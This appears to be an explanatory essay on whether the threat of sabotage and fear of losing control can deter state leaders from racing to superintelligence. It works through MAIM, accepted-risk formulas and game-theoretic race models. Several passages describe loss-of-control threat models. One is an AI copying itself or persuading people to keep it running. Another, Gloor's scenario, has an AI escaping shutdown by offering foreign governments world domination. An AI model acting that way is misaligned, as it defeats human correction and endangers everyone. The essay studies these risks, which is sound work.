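# Dominance-seeking and risk-acceptant leaders facing uncontrollable AI

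## Deterrence by shared fear, and the leaders it may not deter

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from doing something by changing what they expect to happen if they do it. Governments have relied on it since the 1940s to prevent nuclear war, and since 2025 several strategists have proposed something similar for advanced AI. They hope that states will hold back from building AI that nobody can control, because every government has reason to fear the result. Whether states do hold back depends largely on their leaders. A leader who would accept a large chance of catastrophe for a chance to dominate the world might see the same dangers as everyone else and still go ahead. So might a leader who expects to lose power soon and has little left to protect.

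### What there is to fear, and to gain

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Strategists worry most about reaching it through a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation designs a more capable successor. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that, under most projections, such a loop would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that its early stages may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do inside AI companies.

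Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system, and that it harms its builder as well as everyone else. Rendall and colleagues think such a system is more likely to harm people as a by-product of pursuing some goal of its own, for instance by consuming resources they need, than out of malice. Its makers could not count on switching it off, since it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

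The prize is supremacy, a lasting lead so large that no rival state can resist the leading state's terms. Much of the literature calls this a "decisive strategic advantage". Whether superintelligence would deliver it is open to dispute. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests one reason for doubt. Even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon a rival owns, which could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. But deterrence depends more on what leaders believe about the prize than on its actual value.

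The two standard forms of deterrence are punishment and denial. Punishment threatens penalties after the act, such as economic sanctions against an invader. Denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as when governments arm the country that might be invaded. Both examples come from *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours stopping the development of advanced AI. The paper adds that strategists often consider credible denial the more stable of the two, but that denial may not deter unless it makes failure almost certain.

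### The MAIM argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI supremacy by threatening to disable one another's AI projects. The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

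Suppose one state starts a hurried project to build superintelligence. If it loses control of what it builds, its rivals suffer the damage too. If it keeps control, it gains supremacy, and its rivals survive only as long as it lets them. Promises of good behaviour would do little to calm them, and Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take no solace in American assurances of peaceful use. Because the rivals lose either way, they do not need to settle the hard technical question of whether the project is safe before deciding that it must be stopped.

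They also have the means, at least for now. The data centres that train leading models are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could restrict the supply of the best chips for months or years. The methods range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and missile strikes, though Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM's proponents treat strikes as a last resort.

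In the final step, the leaders of the state that began the project foresee the sabotage, conclude that the project will either fail or start a war, and give it up.

Delaney restates this as three claims, with the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur. The claims are that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that it will therefore attack the project, and that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first claim a probability of about 70% and each of the others about 60%, which multiply to roughly a one-in-four chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. These probabilities are one analyst's judgements. The restatement is useful mainly because it shows where the character of leaders matters. The second claim requires a Chinese leader bold enough to attack, and the third requires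 an American leader cautious enough to stop. Delaney allows that the third might fail because hawks win the argument in Washington or because the lure of supremacy makes the risk of war seem acceptable.

Despite the similar name, MAIM deters mostly by denial, whereas MAD deters by punishment. Under MAD, neither side can stop the other's missiles, but each can destroy the other afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja say explicitly that MAIM rests on preemption, not retaliation, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM starts to involve punishment only on the upper rungs of the ladder, where states would attack targets unrelated to AI.

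### Fear of the AI and fear of the rival

Writers often conflate two different restraints. One is fear of the AI itself. Even without a foreign threat, a government holds back because it thinks its own project might escape control and ruin the country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models this restraint using game theory. The key variable in its model is how bad states think losing control would be. If they think it would be bad enough, a moratorium on superintelligence is in each state's own interest.

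The other restraint is fear that rivals will respond to the project with sabotage or war. This fear can deter even a leader who thinks the AI is perfectly safe or who doesn't mind the danger. The leader only needs to believe that rivals are watching and are able and willing to act.

A leader who is willing to risk losing control of an AI fears the AI less, but may still fear sabotage, because the gamble is not worth taking if rivals will wreck the project. MAIM's proponents can therefore concede that some leaders would accept terrible odds from the technology and still hope to deter them. But they cannot concede that these leaders would also accept terrible odds of war with a nuclear-armed rival, because MAIM relies partly on the threat of escalation.

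The fear that a rival will get there first pushes the other way. It gives a state a motive to sabotage the rival, which MAIM needs, but also a motive to race. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a situation in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but build it anyway, since each fears the other's success more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) attributes the difference from the nuclear case to what happens to the side that waits. When both sides have nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, the side that waits survives. The prize needed to justify striking first grows with the destructiveness of the war, and it grows without limit as the chance of disarming the enemy falls towards zero. In a race to powerful AI, the side that waits is dominated if the other succeeds and shares the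 ruin if the other loses control. Fear of the AI restrains only a state's own project, so it does not protect that state from a rival's.

All these fears have to deter the leader who decides whether to build the AI, because no one knows how to deter an AI after control is lost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence requires an adversary who perceives threats and changes course to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI might do neither.

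### The condition about rational actors

Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme requires that destabilising AI be "restricted to rational actors". For everyone else, they propose nonproliferation instead of deterrence. The rogue actors they have in mind are terrorist groups and small pariah states (the second group overlaps with "rogue states", a mainly American label for hostile states said to ignore ordinary restraints). They propose keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of these actors' hands rather than trying to change what they want.

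Nonproliferation is a sensible policy towards terrorists. Nobody expects to talk a doomsday cult out of its aims, but governments can deny it the tools without understanding those aims. However, the policy distinguishes actors by their access to technology, not by their temperament, so it cannot restrain the leader of a great power that already has the chips, engineers and data centres. If that leader is a gambler, only deterrence is left.

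*Superintelligence Strategy* itself acknowledges that fear of losing control may not deter some leaders. It cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggests that similar thinking could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind. The people accepting that risk would be officials of major states, rather than terrorists or pariahs, choosing between two awful outcomes.

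A leader can be rational and still not be deterred. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the forbidden line: a state cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing it, others can monitor it, and they can communicate it clearly. Two concern the threat, which must be credible in both capability and will. The sixth is that the threatened harm outweighs the possible gain, and the seventh is that the other side responds to harms and benefits at all. Only the seventh is about rationality, and leaders meet it if they take consequences into account when they decide. The sixth can still fail for such a leader, because the prize looks so large or the present so bleak that no threat outweighs the possible gain.

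Hendrycks and Khoja have replied to critics that MAD worked even though its assumptions, including rationality, came under strain. They argue that graduated sabotage would slow even a rival pursuing superintelligence "at all costs" and would force it to spend heavily on protecting its project. They also do not believe that a state would, in practice, persist against such a robust response, but they offer no evidence about how leaders behave under pressure to support this last claim.

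### Five leaders who might go ahead

Leaders who would risk everything on an uncontrollable AI are usually not irrational, although they are commonly described that way. In decision theory, a choice is rational if it fits the chooser's beliefs and aims, however unpleasant those are. At least five types of leader might continue such a project, and only one type is irrational in this sense.

A risk-acceptant leader prefers a gamble to a sure outcome equal to the gamble's average. Offered a guaranteed half of some prize or a coin toss for all of it, this leader tosses the coin. This preference is consistent, and it changes which threats work. A certain loss of ten and a one-in-ten chance of losing a hundred have the same average, but a cautious leader fears the gamble more, while a risk-acceptant leader prefers it. Reliable, moderate sabotage should therefore deter a risk-acceptant leader better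 than a vague prospect of terrible war. Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity about red lines as a possible asset. It probably does help deter cautious leaders, but it may encourage a risk-acceptant one to take the chance.

A dominance-seeking leader values supremacy far above a secure share of power, but may not like risk for its own sake and might be careful about budgets and border disputes. An outsider could not distinguish such a leader from a risk-acceptant one by a single decision to build AI. An offer to share the benefits of AI might satisfy many governments, but it gives a dominance-seeking leader little of what that leader wants. Putting supremacy out of reach is more promising. Delaney observes that the size of the gap in capabilities matters more than who finishes first, so a rival who stays close behind removes most of the reason to run the risk.

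The cornered leader expects to lose office, liberty or life if nothing changes. Such a leader may have ordinary tastes and ambitions but sees an unusually bad alternative to taking the risk. Threats of punishment add little when the leader already expects prison or execution, and more pressure may confirm that there is nothing to gain by waiting. Assurance, a credible promise that a state which holds back will not be harmed for it, could help, although a leader who fears a coup at home needs more than promises from abroad. Michael Mazarr, a deterrence scholar at the research organisation RAND, proposes assurance, mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Desperate leaders may also be dangerous when the AI comes from another country's project. Rendall and colleagues cite a scenario from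 the researcher Lukas Gloor in which an AI trying to escape shutdown sends copies of its code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promises them world domination.

Other leaders may not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They see an advantage in this, since a government that does not believe in superintelligence is less likely to start a preventive war over it. Such a government also has little reason to race to build it. A leader who believes in the rewards of superintelligence but not in the loss of control is more worrying. Such a leader may have been promised by engineers that it is safe, and given those beliefs, building it is a reasonable choice. Harsher threats do not correct the beliefs, and may look like a rival's trick to slow the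 project down. Evidence might correct them, especially test results that the leader's own experts can check. Fear of sabotage can still hold such a leader back if the threat is believable. Delaney doubts that it always would be, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

The last type of leader does not weigh consequences at all, whether from delusion, rage or a conviction that the outcome is in God's hands. Strong faith or anger alone does not put a leader in this group, since most angry people still consider the consequences of their actions. But if consequences really have stopped affecting a leader's decisions, MIRI's seventh condition fails, and threats, offers and evidence will not work. The only remaining option is physical prevention, which means keeping the technology away from the leader, disabling the project, or relying on officials and officers who refuse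 to carry out the order. Of the five types of leader, only this one fails the rationality condition in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

A leader can be several of these types at once, and then the remedies can conflict. A dominance-seeking leader may conclude from steady sabotage that supremacy is out of reach. If the same leader is also losing power at home, they may just as easily conclude that time is running out.

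## How much risk of catastrophe a chance at supremacy can justify

The accepted-risk threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a leader still prefers gambling on supremacy to holding back. We can calculate it with basic decision theory from how the leader values the possible outcomes. Leaders with fairly ordinary preferences can have alarmingly high thresholds.

### Calculating the threshold

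Take one leader, and suppose that the rival will do the same thing whatever this leader decides. (Real rivals react to each other, which changes the sums.) Holding back leads to Q, the leader's position without the gamble. Building the AI leads to catastrophe, C, with probability p, and otherwise to supremacy, S. U(S), U(Q) and U(C) are the leader's utilities, numbers that measure how much the leader values each result. A leader who follows expected utility theory multiplies each result's utility by its probability, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the larger total. Such a leader builds the AI if

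(1 − p) × U(S) + p × U(C) > U(Q)

Solving this for p shows that the leader builds whenever p is below

p* = (U(S) − U(Q)) / (U(S) − U(C))

The top of the fraction is how much better supremacy is than holding back, and the bottom is how much better supremacy is than catastrophe.

If a leader values supremacy at 1, catastrophe at 0 and holding back at 0.6, as the head of a secure great power might, the threshold for acceptable risk of catastrophe is 0.4 divided by 1, or 40%. This leader has no special liking for risk and is not desperate, but would still accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

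If 1, 0.6 and 0 are shares of world power, a risk-acceptant leader's utility might be the square of the share. Holding back is then worth 0.36, and the threshold rises to 64%. For a risk-averse leader whose utility is the square root of the share, holding back is worth about 0.77 and the threshold is about 23%.

A bleak alternative can matter more than a taste for risk. A leader who expects subjugation by a rival might value holding back at 0.1. That leader would accept up to a 90% risk of catastrophe, despite having the same attitude to risk as the first.

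So far catastrophe has counted as zero, which fits a leader who thinks only of personal power. A leader who also cares about humanity or posterity might count it as −10. If holding back again counts as 0.6, the threshold is 0.4 divided by 11, or about 4%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. But concern for posterity may not make a leader cautious, because the leader may believe that a rival's victory would ruin posterity too. If catastrophe counts as −10 and holding back means a rival's victory that counts as −5, the threshold is back up to 55%.

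### Why a decision to build does not reveal the motive

Four leaders could have the same threshold for four different reasons.

| Reason for gambling | U(S) | U(Q) | U(C) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bigger prize | 1.67 | 0.6 | 0 | 64% |
| Fear of what holding back will bring | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 64% |
| Relative indifference to catastrophe | 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 64% |
| A taste for risk (squares of 1, 0.6 and 0) | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 64% |

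All four leaders would build at a 50% chance of catastrophe and stop at 70%. If a foreign intelligence agency saw one of them build and knew that the leader believed the chance was 50%, it could conclude that the leader's threshold was above 50%, but it couldn't tell why.

The rows for fear and for risk contain identical utilities. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, argues that the difference between such motives is often meaningless as well as hard to observe. Economists test for risk acceptance by comparing a gamble with its average. This works for money because dollars form an interval scale, meaning that equal steps on it are equal in some sense independent of anyone's preferences. Adding a dollar bill turns $2 into $3 and $5 into $6. Decisions about alliances or wars usually have no such scale, and supremacy presumably has none either. Nobody can say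 what 60% of supremacy would be, so nobody can average supremacy and ruin except by using the leader's own utilities, which already include any taste for risk.

Even when outcomes can be measured on a scale, whether someone counts as risk-acceptant or risk-averse can depend on which scale the analyst picks. O'Neill describes an investor who puts $10,000 away for ten years at an uncertain interest rate. With the utilities O'Neill assigns, the same decision makes the investor risk-acceptant about the interest rate and risk-averse about the final sum.

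O'Neill also objects that historians and political scientists often call a leader risk-acceptant simply for choosing an uncertain course over a safe one. A risk-averse leader will also choose the uncertain course if its expected utility is higher. He suspects hindsight makes this worse, because analysts tend to pick ventures that failed. They might study Kennedy's Bay of Pigs invasion but not his blockade of Cuba.

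This criticism does not rule out comparing leaders. If two leaders face the same choice, O'Neill treats whoever demands a higher chance of success before gambling as more risk-averse. That minimum chance, which he calls the critical probability, is one minus the accepted-risk threshold. The comparison ranks leaders by threshold but does not explain where the thresholds come from. Studies he cites of students and business executives offer some evidence that such rankings are stable, but mainly within one kind of danger, such as physical or monetary danger. A leader's boldness with money or on a battlefield may therefore be poor evidence of how much risk they would take with AI.

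### "Better dead than Red" and three in a million

Taken literally, the slogan "Better dead than Red" means that Q is below C. If catastrophe counts as 0 and defeat as −1, the formula gives a threshold of 200%, so even certain catastrophe would not stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues interpret the slogan more mildly, to mean that losing to an adversary was worse than *risking* nuclear war. They predict that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, which requires a much less extreme preference than the literal slogan. If catastrophe counts as 0, a leader accepts a 10% risk whenever holding back is worth less than 0.9. Even leaders in a comfortable position could meet that condition if they ignored the harm to everyone else. If catastrophe counts as −10, holding back would have to be worth less than −0.1 for a leader to accept the same risk, which is closer to the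 desperation the slogan suggests.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that several powers taking such gambles would be "global Russian roulette", and they contrast this with the first atomic test. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, feared for a time that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. He took the problem to Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped if the chance of destroying the earth were more than about three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want the tolerated risk from AI to stay near that figure. To adopt that limit, a leader who values holding back at 0.6 and supremacy at 1 would have to value catastrophe at about −133,000.

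The story is less reliable than its use as a benchmark suggests. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, roughly nine times stricter. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who ran the theory division at Los Alamos, insisted that ignition was impossible, so there had never been a probability to compare with any limit.

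Accounts also differ on the date, which affects how to read the exchange. Hendrycks and colleagues place it after Germany's defeat, when the United States no longer had to fear a German bomb. Ball places the meeting in July 1943, when that fear remained. Buck quoted Compton as saying it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which is the reverse of the Cold War slogan. If that was his view in 1943, he held it while he believed he was in a race. But Compton was a scientist recalling a risk that his colleagues had ruled out by calculation, so his words are weak evidence of what a head of government would do about a risk that remained.

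Hitler, who sought supremacy, heard of the same danger from Albert Speer, his armaments minister. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of the earth under his rule becoming a glowing star. Even a selfish leader may see catastrophe as a very bad outcome, because he cannot rule a world that has been destroyed. The anecdote does not show that fear restrained Hitler, because the German bomb project stalled for practical reasons.

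### How quickly more stops mattering

Economists have calculated similar thresholds for society as a whole. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long society should run it. The answer depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, but when γ is above 1, well-being cannot rise past a certain level however much people consume.

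Another year of running the AI brings 10% more consumption and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, so society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is now worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption roughly $40,000, a ratio of about six. The ratio rises as people get richer. With log utility, consumption must grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. When γ is 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. When γ is 3, the risk worth accepting is about 2%.

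Jones admits that he made up the annual risk, and his results are very sensitive to it. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should not run the AI at all, even with log utility.

In a second version of the model, the risk comes all at once and the prize is infinite consumption. With log utility, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking, a result Jones finds unappealing. The highest acceptable risk is about 7% when γ is 2 and 2.6% when γ is 3. Longer life justifies more risk, because extra years do not lose their value as quickly as extra goods. If the AI delivers rapid growth and also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk when γ is 2 rises from about 5% to 29%.

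Bostrom (2026) takes the point about longer life much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could give them 1,400, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of immediate death is below 97%. This is the threshold formula with life-years as the utilities. By the same arithmetic, a ruler with ten years left would accept a risk of more than 99%. Bostrom is weighing the interests of everyone now alive, not advising rulers, and his more detailed models include reasons for delay. Still, an old leader who hoped for a cure for ageing could have an extreme threshold without wanting to dominate anyone.

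Jones's society adds up everyone's welfare, whereas a leader may care about little except power. In both cases, it matters whether utility has a ceiling. A leader who would be nearly as content with a secure sphere of influence as with the whole world has little to gain from supremacy, and therefore a low threshold. For a dominance-seeking leader whose satisfaction keeps growing with power, U(S) can be enormous. As U(S) grows, the threshold approaches 100%, however comfortable the present and however bad the catastrophe, as long as both have finite values.

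### Would supremacy last?

The basic formula assumes that a leader who keeps control of the AI gains supremacy and keeps it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely, and those outcomes differ greatly in value. *Against racing to AGI* argues, as Delaney does, that a narrow lead might not be enough for supremacy. It adds that rivals could keep the lead narrow by stealing the leading state's models.

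Suppose that an AI that stays under control brings supremacy only half the time and otherwise leaves the leader no better off than holding back. The comfortable leader's threshold then falls from 40% to 25%, while the threshold for the leader who expects subjugation falls only from 90% to about 82%. Doubts about whether AI would bring supremacy therefore do much more to restrain leaders who have something to lose.

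The danger may continue after the first success. *Against racing to AGI* points out that even if an early system behaves well, a later, more powerful one might escape control. A 10% risk each year adds up to about 65% over a decade, far above the comfortable leader's threshold. A leader would have the chance to slow down only if rivals no longer threatened their supremacy.

### Does anyone know the odds?

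Estimates of p vary so widely that a leader can often find one that supports what they already want to do. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control highly likely if people start a full-speed loop of AI improving AI. *Against racing to AGI* says that the difficulty of controlling such systems is hotly disputed and that no decisive evidence is possible until capable enough systems exist. A leader with a 40% threshold should build if p is 10% and stop if it is 70%. For a leader with a 90% threshold, the dispute hardly matters, because most estimates fall below that.

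Very low risk estimates deserve particular suspicion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated risk is accurate only if the argument behind it is sound. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The same caution applies to claims that disaster is impossible, such as Bethe's, although independent checks can reduce the doubt. An official who promised to keep the risk from AI within Compton's limit would need an argument less likely to be wrong than almost any in science. When the estimate is 10% or more, this correction makes little difference.

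*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Some leaders may dislike not knowing the odds. O'Neill distinguishes this ambiguity aversion from risk aversion and cites experiments that found no correlation between the two. A leader who readily accepts known odds might therefore be reluctant to take a gamble whose odds nobody can state.

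### When the loss is permanent

Expected value can account for a loss that nobody can undo, because anyone who thinks extinction far worse than an ordinary defeat can give U(C) a far lower number. This is the usual reply to the objection that averages are most persuasive when good and bad results even out over many tries, and extinction allows no second try. In Jones's model, which adds up individual lives, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. People who think the chance of extinction is much worse disagree with that valuation, but they can still use the expected value formula.

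If a catastrophe is infinitely bad, the threshold for acceptable risk falls to zero, so any conceivable chance of it rules out action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses this problem but replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Expected utility is a standard for consistent choice, and real leaders may depart from it, for instance by weighing losses more heavily than equal gains.

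A more practical difficulty is that the formula compares building now with never building. It leaves out the option of waiting and building later, which a catastrophe would permanently remove. When Bostrom allows safety research to reduce the danger over time, the best delay is typically a few years unless the starting risk is low. Suppose the risk is 30% today and a year's research would halve it. If supremacy is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, building now is worth 0.7 and building next year 0.85, so even a leader willing to accept a 40% risk should wait. Building now becomes the better choice if the leader sees more than about an 18% chance of losing power during the year and considers that loss at least as bad as catastrophe.

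## Models of two rivals racing towards uncontrollable AI

The accepted-risk threshold applies to a leader whose rival never reacts. In game theory, each side's best choice can depend on the other's, so a leader who would refuse a gamble when acting alone may take it in a race. Theorists who model the AI race disagree about how often that happens, mostly because they make different assumptions about whether one side's restraint does any good.

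### Why rivals usually have a bargain available

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever fight when they know beforehand that fighting will damage both sides. He imagines two players dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

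More generally, suppose that state A would win a war with probability p, and that war would cost the two sides cA and cB, measured as fractions of the stakes. Both sides then prefer to war any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists because war destroys value that a peaceful settlement would leave for the two sides to share.

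Rational states can still fail to reach the bargain for two main reasons. They may bluff about their strength or resolve to get better terms, which leads their rivals to miscalculate. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement, which is how Fearon explains preventive wars. This second problem seems especially bad with superintelligence, since a state that gained supremacy could break any promise it had made.

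Fearon's proof that a bargain exists also assumes that each side is risk-averse or risk-neutral, rather than risk-acceptant. A risk-neutral side is indifferent between a gamble and a sure outcome equal to the gamble's average. Fearon thinks the assumption is reasonable for most leaders, and names Hitler as a possible exception. He compares a risk-acceptant leader to a compulsive gambler, because such a leader would accept one bet after another until the state and regime were gone.

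His example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that one player's utility is the square of their share, and that war still lowers a player's utility by 0.2 on a scale where winning everything counts as 1. Fighting is worth 0.3 to this player, so they will only accept a share whose square is at least 0.3, which is about $55 of the $100. A risk-neutral opponent will settle for $30, so any split that gives the first player between $55 and $70 still works. But if both players' utility is the square of their share, each demands at least $55 and no bargain is possible. A single player can also rule out a bargain if their preferences are extreme enough. If their utility is the fourth power of their share, they demand at least $74, but the risk-neutral opponent will concede no more than $70.

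A dominance-seeking leader, who sees little value in half the world, could have the same utilities. Such a leader would also be hard to compensate in some other way. Fearon points out that states can usually make a dispute divisible with money or concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. This works only if the other side wants what the money or concessions would bring.

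### Brinkmanship as an auction in shared risk

A nuclear power can credibly threaten to let a crisis become more dangerous, even though it cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it too. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in the 1960s, and strategists call the practice brinkmanship. Each side raises the risk of a war neither wants, until one can no longer stand the risk and gives way.

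In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome, and nuclear crises to auctions in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. But Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he can outbid much stronger enemies.

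The accepted-risk formula roughly estimates how much risk each side will bid. If a state values prevailing at 1, backing down at 0.6 and war at 0, it will accept up to a 40% risk of war. A rival that values backing down at only 0.3 will accept up to 70%. If both sides know these numbers, the first state gives way. The less fearful side gains whether its boldness comes from ambition, desperation or a liking for risk. Leaders can also gain by pretending to be less fearful than they are.

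Real leaders do not know each other's limits, which weakens the advantage of being bold. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) models a crisis in which each state is unsure how resolved the other is. In the model, the more resolved state may lose, and greater resolve can even make a state less likely to win.

Brinkmanship describes well what might follow a threat to bomb a data centre. If the builder of the AI is more willing than the saboteur to risk war, the saboteur may back down. Brinkmanship describes the race to build the AI less well, because a state can end a nuclear crisis by giving way, but giving way in the race does not protect it from its rival's AI.

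### When the cost of catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance scholar David Tan first circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, turns this difference into a model. Two states are racing, and whichever deploys its AI first is the leader. V is the value of the AI if it stays under control, I is what the leader pays to build it, and π is the probability that it does stay under control. D is the damage each side suffers if it does not. In Tan's notation S is the follower's share of V, not supremacy. The expected payoffs are

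Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D, the expected damage from a catastrophe, appears in both lines. It therefore cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead once V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

This is the preemption threshold, and D does not appear in it. A state that only asked whether deploying the AI was worthwhile in itself would wait until the leader's payoff was above zero. That requires V to be above the survival threshold, which does depend on D:

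(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose that I is 10, S is 0 (the winner takes everything) and π is 0.5 (an even chance of losing control). The preemption threshold is 20, however large D is. The survival threshold is 1,020 when D is 1,000, and 10,020 when D is 10,000. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because states in it race to deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off. The payoffs at V = 500 show why.

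| Outcome for one state | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys first | −260 | −4,760 |
| Follows | −500 | −5,000 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Both states would be better off if neither deployed. But if one of them is going to deploy, each would rather be first. Being first is worth 240 more than following whether D is 1,000 or 10,000, so a larger catastrophe increases their combined loss from racing without making either state more cautious.

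Tan's players would race even though they are risk-neutral. Making one of them risk-acceptant changes little, because the chance of catastrophe is the same for the leader and the follower. The leader's only extra gamble is the 10 spent on building the AI. A risk-acceptant state would deploy at some value between 10 and 20, instead of at 20.

The states in the model also compete for the prize without any added fear of subjugation. Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but when S is 0 and the rival keeps control of the AI, the follower's payoff is zero, the same as if nobody had built it. If we count subjugation as a loss of 100, a state in the example would deploy first to stop its rival, even if the AI were worth nothing.

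The paper's condition for when the suicide region exists contains a mistake. As printed, it depends on V, although neither threshold does. Comparing the two thresholds directly shows that the region exists whenever

D > S × I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

When S is 0, any positive D is enough. If the follower keeps 40% of the value, D only has to be above 40 in the example. Under the corrected condition, the suicide region is easier to enter than a reader of the printed version might think.

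The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything is less secure. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon, like Delaney, doubts that AI would free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state attempting a disarming first strike would have one chance to carry out an enormously complicated operation that nobody could test in advance. Even perfect missile defences might not protect it, because the weaker state could smuggle nuclear weapons into its cities. If Fearon is right, the follower keeps more than Tan assumes. But a moderate share for the follower does not end the race. With S at 0.4, the preemption threshold rises only from 20 to 100, and the incentive to deploy first disappears only at an equal split.

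### What if holding back also stops the rival?

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway, as Tan acknowledges. His game begins after the race has started, and he treats the rival's acceleration as the default rather than something a state's own behaviour might prevent.

Suppose instead that there is a probability r that holding back would make the rival hold back too, perhaps because the two have an agreement that each can check. If S is 0, a risk-neutral state should deploy only when V is above

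(I + r(1 − π)D) / π

When r is 0, this is the preemption threshold, and when r is 1, it is the survival threshold. When r is between 0 and 1, the threshold again depends on D. Even a 10% chance of stopping the rival raises the threshold in the example from 20 to 120 when D is 1,000, and to 1,020 when D is 10,000. So fear of catastrophe can restrain states as long as they have some hope that their rival will hold back too. The model describes what happens once rivals lose that hope, but it doesn't show that they must lose it.

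A taste for risk matters much more here than in the original model. Suppose a risk-acceptant leader measures each outcome by how far it is above the worst one and squares the result, and the rival will certainly hold back if this leader does. With D at 1,000, a risk-neutral leader would hold back until V reached 1,020, but the risk-acceptant leader would deploy once V reached about 428. If V is 500, two risk-neutral leaders could keep an agreement that the risk-acceptant leader would break. Once a cautious opponent expects the risk-acceptant leader to deploy regardless, the opponent's own r falls to zero, and it should race at any V above 20, even though its preferences haven't changed.

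Confidence in one's own engineers can be similarly harmful. Tan extends the model to states that think their own AI is safer than their rival's. D then gives the state a reason to deploy sooner instead of cancelling out. Suppose a leader gives his own project a 50% chance of staying under control and the rival's only 40%. If D is 1,000, being first reduces the expected loss by 100, far more than the 10 it costs to build the AI. The more this leader fears a catastrophe, the stronger his reason to hurry. A leader who thought the rival's project was safer would likewise have a reason to let the rival go first, but political leaders rarely seem to think that way.

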